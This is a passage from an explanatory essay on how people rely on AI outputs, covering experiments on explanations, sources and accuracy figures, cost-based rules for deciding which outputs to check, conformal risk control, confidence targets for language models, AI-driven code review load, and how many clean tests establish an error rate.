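The explanations in most of these experiments came from older programs with a fixed set of outputs. Chatbots generate text with large language models, and they usually add a paragraph of supporting detail even when nobody asks. That paragraph gives reasons to accept the answer, but it may have little to do with how the model produced it. Many chatbots also link to sources. These links seem to fit what Fok and Weld recommend, because a reader can open the page and check whether it supports the answer.

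In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of explanations and sources separately. They gave 308 American adults eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta. The answer was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources, and every participant saw all eight combinations.

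Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Agreement rose by 11 percentage points when Theta was right (from 67.2% to 78.2%) and by 4.6 points when it was wrong (from 78.2% to 82.8%). In the researchers' regression, explanations multiplied the odds of agreeing with a right answer by about 1.8. Sources were more useful because they raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10 points.

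The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published rates. They show the share of questions people would get right if Theta were right 50% of the time, as in the experiment, or 90% of the time, assuming people's behaviour stayed the same.

| What Theta showed | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct overall, Theta 50% accurate | Correct overall, Theta 90% accurate |
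|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

When Theta was wrong, adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the sources' benefit. This matters because chatbots commonly show both. But sources alone are best only when the AI's accuracy is below roughly 57%. Above that, showing both is better, because persuading people to agree helps when the AI is usually right. At 90% accuracy, every group would do much worse than someone who copied Theta's answers. These figures shouldn't be taken as predictions, because people would probably trust a better system more.

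(People agreed with bare wrong answers more than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.)

Explanations also made people less curious. When a wrong answer came without sources, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if it had no explanation, but only 28% did if it had one. The figures for right answers were almost the same, so explanations satisfied people about as well when the answer was wrong as when it was right.

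People can check an answer against its sources only if they open them, and participants clicked on at least one source in 25.8% of the cases where they could. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked and 45 clicked every time. In a smaller study by the same team, in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, the rate was 63.8%, perhaps because they were being observed.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened the sources reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People chose whether to open them, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. The 37.0% is also surprisingly low, given that the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

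Some participants took links as a reason to believe Theta, and 29 said they had rejected answers because they had no links. Trusting an answer because it has links is risky when the links are bad. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, cites earlier work in which citations increased trust even though they only weakly supported the answer.

Explanations did help people catch errors when they contradicted themselves. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations did, which gave people a way to check the answer. In the one about Brazil, Theta answered "yes" and then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. Kim and colleagues didn't plan the contradictions,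 however, so the difference may partly reflect those three questions. The other nine wrong explanations were consistent, and a system better at writing wrong explanations would presumably contradict itself less often.

### Showing the reasoning or the evidence

Some language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a company can show it to users. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) tested how seeing this reasoning affects people's decisions. Participants agreed with the AI 88.7% of the time when they saw no reasoning and 90.7% when they saw extensive reasoning. The researchers then gave participants a relevant fact, "personality fit", and told them the AI didn't have it. Agreement was 77.3% without reasoning and 81.7% with it. So the reasoning made people defer more even when they had important information that the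 AI lacked. Brief reasoning had about the same effect as extensive reasoning, which suggests that people were responding to its presence more than its content.

Breaking an answer into separate claims and showing the evidence for each should make checking easier. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that does this for answers to questions about academic papers. The 26 participants said they trusted the language model less with the interface, but the study found no significant change in how much they relied on the model. With so few participants, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also mention that several participants, short of time, did little editing of the AI's text.

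*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a similar contrast between evidence and explanations. People who used the AI's explanations more in their decisions also reported relying on the AI more (a small correlation of 0.26), while people who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less. The evidence may not have made people sceptical, since those who were already sceptical may have been more likely to look at it.

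Warnings don't seem to be a simple alternative. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images. The experiment tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was unsure of, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task. But they generally failed to make people better at following the AI when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong, and some participants became more confident after a bad decision. A method that makes people suspicious of every answer will reduce overreliance, but it will also make them reject correct answers.

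### Telling people how accurate the system is

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) examined whether people respond sensibly to a stated accuracy rate, as those who prefer testing to explanations might hope. In the first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether a speed dater would want to see their date again, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their own. The researchers told different groups that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate in earlier tests, and gave one group no accuracy figure. All the groups saw the same predictions.

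The stated accuracy had a statistically significant but small effect. Buijsman reports that people agreed with the model 81% of the time if they had heard it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time if they had heard it was 60% accurate. Halfway through, participants learned how well they and the model had actually done, and this also had a modest effect in the right direction. In versions of the experiment where the model had been right only 55% of the time, people still agreed with it in about 75% of cases afterwards, compared with 85% to 90% where it had been right every time. Some of this agreement would have occurred anyway, since people often make the same prediction as the model by themselves.

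In other experiments, people mostly ignored a good system. In a 2023 study by Schemmer and colleagues, which Buijsman describes, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, then could change their answers after seeing the output of an AI that was 86% accurate. They were right 55.5% of the time without the AI and 53.9% with it, although they earned extra money for correct answers. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Buijsman also cites a 2023 study by He and colleagues in which people did no better with a more accurate AI. Other work has linked this to people overestimating their own ability.

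The recruiters who did worse with a more accurate AI made the opposite mistake. In that 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, 181 professionals assessed 44 job candidates. Those whose AI was 85% accurate spent less time and made fewer clicks than those whose AI was 75% accurate. Experience helped with the weaker AI but hurt with the stronger one, apparently because experienced recruiters were more likely to think for themselves, which is more useful when the AI is often wrong.

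More detailed accuracy figures may work better. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) asked 272 people to predict whether individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. People with no AI scored 78.0%. Those who saw predictions from an AI that was right 80% of the time scored 79.0%, and those who were also told its accuracy scored 79.6%. Neither improvement was significant. Knowing the AI's accuracy made people follow it more, but this was little use because they couldn't tell from the figure when to follow it.

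Two other groups saw a figure for each case. The group shown the AI's confidence in its prediction scored 82.5%, and the group shown how accurate the AI had been for similar individuals scored 81.5%. Both did significantly better than people with no AI and slightly better than the AI alone. But people also followed the AI more when it was wrong and the figure for that case was misleadingly high.

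Lai and Tan's earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews also gives some support to showing people accuracy figures. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed the experiment and separated two ways people could lose points. They could follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or they could fail to distinguish the cases where the AI does better from those where they do. People who saw the model's accuracy did about as well on overall reliance as people who saw highlighted words, and they were better at telling the cases apart. This is a little surprising, since an overall accuracy figure is the same for every review.

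### What short experiments leave out

Most of these studies paid members of the public to make quick decisions about matters that didn't affect them. Kim and colleagues' participants typically finished in about 15 minutes, and Zhang's participants earned a bonus of one penny for each correct answer. Yin and colleagues found that paying people 10 cents per correct prediction made no significant difference, but they warn that much higher stakes, such as those of a doctor's life-or-death decisions, might make a difference.

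Professionals may well treat an AI's answers differently from paid volunteers taking a quiz. Dermatologists who reviewed DERM's proposed discharges overturned 36% of them, so they don't seem to have trusted it blindly. They had seen many moles before and had good reason to fear missing a cancer. This doesn't show that they would catch every mistake.

The AI in an experiment also tends to make far more mistakes than a system in everyday use. Kim's team set Theta's accuracy at 50% so that they could compare right and wrong answers evenly, and *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) did the same with eight science and maths problems per person. In ordinary use, someone might see a hundred good answers before a bad one, which could easily make them less watchful. A session with eight questions can't measure that effect. It also can't show whether someone who uses the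 same system for a year learns which kinds of question it gets wrong or just stops checking.

Kim's participants saw one prepared answer and couldn't reply to it, whereas chatbot users can ask again, challenge the answer or search elsewhere. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that conversation records show what users type next, but not what they privately believe or finally decide. Neither experiments nor conversation records show how often people act on a wrong answer without saying so.

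These experiments usually count it as the user's mistake to follow an answer that turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld object that this judges a decision by its outcome. They would ask whether the person relied on whichever was more likely to be right, themselves or the AI, given what they could know. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, following the AI is sensible even when it errs. Participants who followed Theta on a question they knew nothing about may not have been careless, particularly if they had no idea how often it was wrong.

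### A problem for both camps

Experiments mostly suggest that a fluent explanation makes users more likely to agree with an AI's answer, unless the explanation contains something they can check and they check it. This seriously weakens the claim that explanations protect users from errors. People who want AI systems to explain themselves often make that claim because they assume reading an explanation helps users reject bad answers. The finding does not affect the argument that users have an ethical right to an explanation.

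Users also respond weakly to accuracy figures, which is a problem for people who prefer testing. A single figure is of limited use even to a perfectly rational user. If she knows only that the AI is right 90% of the time and she is right 80% of the time, her best policy is to always follow the AI. Together they will then be right 90% of the time, and her own knowledge will add nothing. To do better, she needs to know when the AI is likely to be wrong.

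Test results can help users decide which AI answers to check, if the results are detailed enough. Fok and Weld give the example of a user who knows that an AI rarely raises a false alarm, and so accepts its positive results and checks only the negative ones. Similarly, an experienced photographer trusts a camera's automatic exposure except in snow.

An organisation can also act on test results without relying on each user's judgement. A hospital that knows how often DERM wrongly clears a cancer can require a second read of every all-clear, or of none, whatever individual dermatologists think of the program. It can't base such a rule on explanations, because an explanation works only by persuading or warning the user in each case.

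## How much checking a single output deserves

Checks take time, and most of them find nothing wrong. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how likely the output is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, how good the check is, and how much time and money it takes. The same factors apply to a person with one answer from a chatbot and to a hospital deciding whether to give all of its all-clear results a second read or none of them.

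### The basic rule

Suppose a firm uses an AI system to extract payment terms from contracts. Five quantities matter:

- *p* is the probability that an output is wrong.
- *L* is the loss from an error that nobody catches.
- *d* is the probability that a check detects an error if there is one.
- *r* is the cost of correcting an error once somebody has found it.
- *c* is the cost of the check.

Without checks, the firm expects to lose *p·L* per output. With checks, it pays *c* every time, pays *r* for each error it catches, and still loses *L* on each error it misses:

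expected cost with checking = c + p·d·r + p·(1 − d)·L

Checking pays if this is less than *p·L*, which simplifies to:

p·d·(L − r) > c

Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong, an uncaught error costs £2,000, a correction costs £100 and a check catches 90% of errors. Catching an error saves £1,900, so a check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × £1,900 = £34.20, before counting the cost of the check itself. The firm should therefore check each output if a check costs less than that. The checks miss one error in ten, so the residual error rate is 0.2%, or one output in 500.

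A firm can estimate the formula's *p* by testing the system, but few firms know their own *d*, and it may be much lower than they think. In the experiment with the fictional AI Theta, people who opened the sources behind a wrong answer reached the right one only 37% of the time. If the firm's checkers did no better, a check would be worth at most about £14.

The rule also assumes that checkers never reject a correct output. If they wrongly reject 5% of correct outputs, and each false alarm costs £100 to sort out, the most a check is worth falls from £34.20 to £29.30. False alarms can matter far more when errors are rare. When dermatologists gave DERM's all-clears a second read, they overturned about 107 other all-clears for each cancer they found.

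Those second reads found about one cancer per 300 reviews, so *p·d* is roughly 1/300. They are worthwhile only if finding one of these cancers is worth more than 300 reviews and the resulting false alarms. If a review cost £20 (an invented figure), each cancer found would cost £6,000 before counting the false alarms. Most of these cancers were low-risk, so it is less obvious that the reads are worthwhile than it would be for melanoma.

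Checks can also be more or less thorough. If each reading of a contract costs £10 and catches half of the remaining errors, the first reading saves £19 on average and the second saves £9.50. The firm should read each contract only once, because a second reading would catch more errors but cost more than it saves.

People seem to check more when they expect more errors. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Among those who had trouble with unreliable or locally irrelevant outputs, 91.5% said they verified what the AI told them, compared with 80.8% of the others. Both figures are self-reported and far above the 25.8% of cases in which Theta's users clicked on a source.

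### Capping errors instead of minimising losses

A person who minimises expected loss checks every output if the check is cheap enough and none if it isn't, as long as the outputs all look equally risky. Somebody who wants to keep the residual error rate below a limit behaves quite differently. They need to check only enough outputs to meet the limit. If they choose which ones at random, that share is:

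share to check = (1 − limit ÷ p) ÷ d

With the same AI and the same checkers as before, the two policies lead to these decisions:

| Cost of one check | Minimise expected loss | Keep errors below 0.5% | Keep errors below 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | check all | check 83% | check none |
| £30 | check all | check 83% | check none |
| £60 | check none | check 83% | check none |

A person who sets a fixed limit on the error rate ignores what a check costs. With a limit of 3%, they skip even a £5 check that would save £34.20. With a limit of 0.5%, they pay £60 for the same saving, which makes sense only if an uncaught error costs them at least £3,433. A limit of 0.1% would be impossible to meet without a better AI or better checks, because checking everything still leaves 0.2% of outputs wrong. Adding a second checker who missed errors independently of the first would reduce that to 0.02%.

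A limit set without regard to cost is useful when nobody can put a credible price on the harm. It also protects people who could not survive a large loss. A 1-in-50 chance of losing £2,000 and a 1-in-50,000 chance of losing £2 million both have an expected cost of £40, but the larger loss would bankrupt many small firms. A risk-averse owner could reasonably pay more than £40 to remove that risk.

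### Trusting, verifying or ignoring an output

So far we have assumed that the firm must use the output, but it could also discard it. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models this choice for readers of research papers, which AI has made much easier to write but not necessarily easier to check. The same reasoning applies to other AI outputs.

Suppose an output has a probability *q* of being correct. Using it brings a value *V* if it is correct and causes damage *D* if it is wrong, and verifying it costs *c*. The three choices have these expected payoffs:

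- ignore it: 0
- trust it: q·V − (1 − q)·D
- verify it, and use it only if it is correct: q·V − c

Verifying an output is better than ignoring it when *q*, the probability that it is correct, is at least *c ÷ V*, and better than trusting it when *q* is below 1 − *c ÷ D*. Here *c* is the cost of verification, *V* is the value of a correct output and *D* is the damage done by a wrong one. If a correct output is worth £100, a wrong one does £2,000 of damage and verification costs £30, people should ignore outputs that are less than 30% likely to be correct, trust those that are at least 98.5% likely to be, and verify the rest.

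As verification gets more expensive, the middle range shrinks from both ends and disappears once the cost reaches *VD ÷ (V + D)*, about £95 here. At or above that cost, people should trust an output if its probability of being correct is at least *D ÷ (V + D)*, or 95.2%, and otherwise ignore it.

These bounds assume that verification catches every error. In a footnote, Kuhle gives the payoff when it catches only some. If checks catch 90% of errors, people should still trust outputs that are more than about 98.3% likely to be correct without checking them, but they should now ignore any that are less than 77% likely to be correct, up from 30%. One missed error cancels out the value of 20 correct outputs, so checking mostly wrong outputs to find the correct ones is rarely worthwhile.

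Kuhle mainly studies what happens to a whole field. Readers have limited attention, and time spent checking one paper is time taken from another, so a flood of easily produced papers makes each check harder to justify. In the model, readers verify a shrinking share of papers and end up trusting authors with good reputations and ignoring everyone else. AI reverses this only if it reduces the work of checking proportionally faster than the work of writing.

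The model is purely theoretical, but reputation does affect real reviewers. Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022) in which 23% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when they saw only its Nobel laureate co-author's name, 48% when the paper was anonymous, and 65% when they saw only the junior co-author's name.

### How checking ability changes what people delegate

The effort of checking also affects whether people give a task to an AI at all. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, use an AI's result unchecked, or check the AI's result and redo the task if she finds an error. She catches more errors the harder she looks, but each extra bit of effort catches fewer additional errors and is harder to put in.

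In the notation of the basic rule, the AI's error rate is *p* and the chance that she spots a mistake is *d*. Her benefit from checking is:

p·d·(S·w − r) − c

Here *S* is how much more success is worth to her than failure, *w* is the probability that she gets the task right when she redoes it, and *r* is the cost of redoing it. The basic rule is the special case in which she always gets it right. A worker who often fails at the task herself gains less from catching the AI's mistakes.

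In the basic version of the model, tasks are all alike, so if one is worth delegating, all of them are. A slight difference in how well two workers check output can therefore lead one to do everything by hand and the other to delegate everything.

By default, the paper assumes that the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Under its formulas, a worker who is fairly quick at the task switches from doing it herself to delegating it once she can catch about 35% of the AI's mistakes. Just below that point, she does every task herself and 75% of the results are right, while just above it she delegates everything and only 74% are right. The switch is still rational for her because the effort she saves outweighs the extra mistakes, though her employer might weigh the two differently. Delegating produces more accurate results than her own work only if she catches more than 38% of the AI's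 mistakes.

A better AI can have a similar effect on people who are bad at checking, because they may start delegating before they can catch enough of its errors. Workers who overestimate the AI delegate too much in more situations. How sharp the switch is depends partly on the assumptions. Huang and colleagues find that it becomes gradual if each additional task is harder to hand over than the last.

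They also show how to fit the model to real data, using one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without an AI. A diagnosis counted as right only if it matched the experts on all 14 possible conditions. The published rates correspond to 17 right diagnoses for the clinician alone, 14 for the AI alone and 15 for the clinician with the AI. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI but, on the model's assumptions, caught only about 9% of its mistakes. The two-case difference between the clinician's results with and without the AI could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues do not present the exercise as a test of their theory.

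### Ranking outputs by confidence

An error rate of 2% is an average, and some outputs are riskier than others. Suppose the contract firm has 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and the AI states its confidence in each. If the 200 least confident outputs contain 16 of the errors, then *p* is 8% in that group and 0.5% among the other 800. A check is worth up to £136.80 in the first group but only up to £8.55 in the second.

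If each check costs £20, the firm should check only the 200. Its total expected cost, including the errors it misses, would be £16,640, compared with £25,800 for checking everything and £40,000 for checking nothing. Its residual error rate would be 0.56%, rather than the 0.2% it would get by checking everything. That rate is acceptable if the aim is to minimise losses, but not if the limit is 0.5%.

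The firm should rank outputs by the expected loss that a check would prevent, rather than by confidence alone, because the stakes differ too. A 1% chance of an error in a £100,000 payment deserves a check before a 10% chance of an error in a £500 one.

In *PA-User*, Zerhoudi (2026) simulated users who accept, verify or discard answers based on their trust in the source, the stakes and a limited supply of effort. They verified 34.5% of the answers, and their losses on high-stakes questions, on the study's own scale, were 29% lower than if they had accepted everything. No real people took part, and the simulation assumed that checks are correct 80% of the time, so it mainly shows that selective checking can work if people behave sensibly.

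Ranking outputs by confidence fails if confidence has little to do with whether the answer is right. A standard measure of this is how often a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 100% means confidence separates the two perfectly, and 50% means it is no better than chance for choosing what to check.

### Selective prediction and conformal methods

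In selective prediction, a system answers only when its expected error is low enough and otherwise declines. Raising the confidence threshold reduces the number of wrong answers, but the system then declines more questions, which a person usually has to review.

Even with a perfect confidence score, a minimum share of outputs needs review. If 10% of answers are wrong and the user wants no more than 2% errors among those the system gives, the system has to decline at least 8.2% of questions. That is enough only if every declined answer would have been wrong. In general, the minimum share is *(μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)*, where *μ* is the original error rate and *α* is the limit on errors among the answers given. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) credits Kotte with proving that any method that makes no assumptions about how the data are distributed has to decline at least this share.

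The practical problem is choosing the threshold. A firm could try several thresholds on old cases and choose the one that produced few enough errors, but it might just have been lucky with those cases. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, adds a margin for this. It works as follows when the loss is simply whether the system gives a wrong answer:

1. The user chooses an error level *α*, such as 2%.
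2. They collect *n* cases with known answers that the developers didn't use to build the system.
3. For each possible threshold, they count the wrong answers that the system would have given.
4. They choose the lowest threshold for which *(wrong answers + 1) ÷ (n + 1)* is no more than *α*.

Adding 1 counts the next case as a mistake. With 100 cases and a 2% limit, this method allows one wrong answer, while a simple count would allow two. With fewer than 49 cases, no threshold meets the 2% limit even if the system makes no mistakes, so the system has to decline everything.

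The method guarantees that the chance of a wrong answer to the next question is at most *α*. *CARE* (2026), which uses the method to limit false statements in medical summaries, sets out its two main conditions. A more cautious threshold must never increase the loss for any case, and the old and new cases must be exchangeable, which roughly means that the new case could just as well have been one of the old ones.

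Exchangeability is easy to violate. The contract firm might take on clients in another country, or its staff might start using the AI only for difficult contracts. In either case, the guarantee would no longer apply to the old threshold. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also tunes its thresholds on separate data, and claims no such guarantee when the questions change.

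Users can also misread what the guarantee covers. In the steps above, *α* limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If a system answers only a fifth of the questions, it can meet a 2% limit even though 10% of the answers it gives are wrong. A system that never answers also meets the limit, as *Pause and Reflect* (2026) points out. A reader cares about the error rate among the answers given, which is harder to control because it can rise if a stricter threshold removes mostly correct answers. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes several newer methods designed to control this rate.

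The basic guarantee is also an average over all the sets of old cases the firm might have collected, and the set it actually has may be unrepresentative. Other versions guarantee with, say, 90% probability that the error rate stays below the limit, but they have to be more cautious. In *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters false claims out of image descriptions, a nominal limit of 10% became 17% after the researchers allowed for having tried many thresholds.

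These methods are the most direct way for a user to turn a risk tolerance into a checking policy, since the user picks *α*. They don't make the AI more accurate or its confidence more informative. If the confidence scores are poor, the guarantee still holds, but the system declines most questions.

### Telling the AI how sure it has to be

A user with no set of past cases can tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating a confidence target in the questions used to test language models, such as an instruction to answer only if more than 75% confident. The question would also give the scoring rule, under which a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t ÷ (1 − t)* points, where *t* is the target. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%.

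These penalties make honesty the best strategy. If a model has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score for answering is *q − (1 − q)·t ÷ (1 − t)*, which is above zero only when *q* is greater than *t*. This is equivalent to Kuhle's choice between trusting and ignoring. If a wrong answer does 20 times as much damage as a correct one is worth, both formulas give a threshold of 95.2%.

The proposal is a response to how developers usually test models. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty. A later version of the work, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives an example from a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got over three quarters of the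 questions wrong and still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. (Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.)

The 2026 paper also tested whether models adjust to a stated target. Four leading models of late 2025, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, received 4,326 factual questions with targets of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. They declined more questions as the target rose, but not nearly enough. At the 75% and 90% targets, all four had negative scores, so they would have scored higher by never answering. A negative score at the 90% target means fewer than 90% of the answers given were right.

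All four models scored higher at every target when they answered twice and declined if their two answers disagreed. At the 0% target, where they were told to always answer, they picked the better of their two answers instead of declining.

Newer models may follow such instructions better, but a user shouldn't assume that "only answer if you are 90% sure" will produce answers that are right 90% of the time. The instruction is easy to add and probably removes some bad guesses, but somebody still has to compare the answers with known ones to find the error rate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also says that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm, which depends on the application and its users, but that this is impractical for a general benchmark. A user with one particular task is in a better position to choose the penalty.

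### A measurement of the review burden

Prerit Ahuja's *The Checking Problem* measured how much checking these signals might save in office work. It tested four language models in three set-ups on six tasks typical of regulated financial firms, such as extracting fund terms and screening names against a list. Each of the 72 configurations ran three times, producing 5,093 scored elements (single items in the output, such as one fee).

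In the plain set-up, the model only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a passage for each element, state its confidence and decline if the document didn't contain the answer. The third added a step in which the model checked its own work against the document. Ahuja used half of the cases to find how high the model's stated confidence in an element had to be for a reviewer to skip it, then applied that threshold to the other half. The residual error rate could be at most 1% of elements.

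| Set-up | Accuracy | Share a person must review | Configurations within the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Citations and stated confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| Citations, confidence and self-check | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 |

The plain tool was slightly more accurate than the other two, but reviewers using it could not tell which elements were risky, so they would have had to review everything. Changing the instructions to ask for citations and confidence roughly halved the review work, though it did not make the AI more accurate. Three configurations in 20 still let through more errors than the limit, and a firm would not know in advance whether its own was one of them.

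The self-check's review burden of 44% makes it look better than it was. Ahuja calculated in hindsight that reviewers would have needed to check 47% of its elements to stay within the limit. The actual figure is probably lower because the threshold let too many errors through. The self-check also broke the limit most often and took nearly twice as long as the second set-up.

The confidence scores were not very good at separating correct elements from wrong ones. In the second set-up, a correct element had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 63% of the time. When the models summarised real company filings, the figure was 52%, hardly better than chance. About 5% of the elements in the second set-up were wrong, so with a perfect ranking, people would have needed to review only about 5% of them to meet the limit, not 49%. Some of the saving presumably came from easy tasks such as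 extracting fund terms, where every model was always right.

The study's main weakness is that nobody reviewed anything. Its calculation treats every reviewed element as correct, which amounts to setting *d* at 100%. Reviewers who caught 90% of the errors would leave about 0.5% of elements wrong, half the allowance, even if they reviewed everything.

It is also the work of one independent researcher, who describes his standards for acceptable performance as one practitioner's view. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real ones. One answer in his answer key was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers until he noticed that the results looked implausible. Such an error would also undermine a conformal guarantee, because the method assumes the known answers are correct. The finding that confidence scores can reduce review is plausible, but the 49%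 figure shouldn't be used to plan staffing elsewhere.

### When there are more outputs than reviewers

Software companies show what happens when AI produces work faster than people can check it. Programmers submit code changes as pull requests, which a colleague traditionally reviews before the changes go in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year.

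The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer, which He and colleagues count as substantive review, fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, people still commented on about two thirds more of them than before. But the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, assuming all these figures start from the same period. This is close to what Kuhle's model predicts when attention is scarce, although the company rationed attention by its own rules rather than by authors' reputations.

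It isn't clear that the company made a mistake. By the basic rule, dropping a check is right if it would rarely have found anything that mattered. The share of changes that programmers later reversed fell slightly, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects and any long-term damage to the code, so they rule out only a sudden collapse in quality. The evidence also comes from a single company with generous AI budgets and many new projects.

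Human approvals are hard to interpret too. Both before and after the change, about half of the pull requests had an approval without a comment. The reviewer may have read the code carefully and found no problems, or may have had a long queue and approved it without reading carefully. The company can't tell which from its records, so it can't use them to work out its reviewers' *d*.

Automated review takes few resources, so the rule favours it even if it catches few errors. But it may catch fewer than its reputation suggests, because an AI reviewer that makes the same mistakes as the AI programmer will approve them. Kuhle cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues (a different group from the Theta team) in which, on one leaderboard, two models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong.

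Studies elsewhere differ on how much work is left for people. He and colleagues found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to the final decision but went through no more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, who found that people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), StrongDM tells its AI agents that humans must not review the code, while others in the industry want a human involved at every step.

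He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and then keep track of the code that people no longer read. A sensible way to do this is to review a small random sample of the changes exempted from review. This will usually look like wasted effort, since those changes were rated as safe. But without the sample, the company could not tell if *p* had risen among them.

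## How many tests it takes to establish an error rate

The rules for deciding which outputs to check depend on *p*, the probability that an output is wrong, and the most direct way to estimate *p* is a test. A system that errs quite often can easily pass a short test, so it may be premature to conclude that a new tool works after finding no mistakes in a few cases, as many people do. For the rarest and most serious failures, nobody can run a long enough test.

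### A run without errors

Suppose an accountant tries a tool on 20 invoices and it reads all of them correctly. If the tool's error rate is *p* per invoice and the errors are independent, the chance of 20 correct readings is (1 − p)²⁰. That chance is 36% if the true error rate is 5%, so the clean run is only weak evidence against 5%. It is less than one in a thousand if the rate is 30%, so she can safely rule out 30%.

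The upper confidence bound lies between these two rates. At 95% confidence, it is the error rate at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5% of the time. With *α* for the 5% and *n* for the number of trials:

(1 − p)ⁿ = α

Solving for *n* gives the number of clean trials needed to show that the error rate is below *p*, and solving for *p* gives the bound after *n* clean trials:

n = ln(α) ÷ ln(1 − p)

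p = 1 − α^(1/n)

After 20 clean trials the bound is 13.9%, so the accountant has shown only that the tool probably misreads fewer than one invoice in seven. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the bound is about 3 ÷ n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in 1983 in a paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

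| Limit to show at 95% confidence | Clean run needed |
|---|---|
| 14% of answers | 20 answers |
| 5% of answers | 59 answers |
| 1% of answers | 299 answers |
| 0.1% of answers | 2,995 answers |
| 10⁻⁹ failures per hour | about 3 billion hours |

The 95% describes how the test performs across systems, not the chance that this particular tool is within the limit. That chance also depends on how likely the tool was to be within the limit before the test. A buyer who gives the 299-case test to 20 products, each with a true error rate of 1%, should expect about one of them to pass by luck.

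A test also counts only if the error in question could have occurred in it. DERM can miss a cancer only in a patient who has one, so showing that it misses fewer than 5% of cancers takes 59 cancers without a miss. About 6% of urgent referrals have cancer, so a hospital would need about 980 referrals to get 59 cancers. A general screening programme with 16 melanomas per 10,000 people would need about 37,000 people to get 59 melanomas.

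### What one error does to the bound

A single error raises the bound considerably, particularly in a short test:

| Errors seen | Bound after 20 trials | Bound after 299 trials | Trials needed to show less than 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9% | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 21.6% | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 28.3% | 2.1% | 628 |

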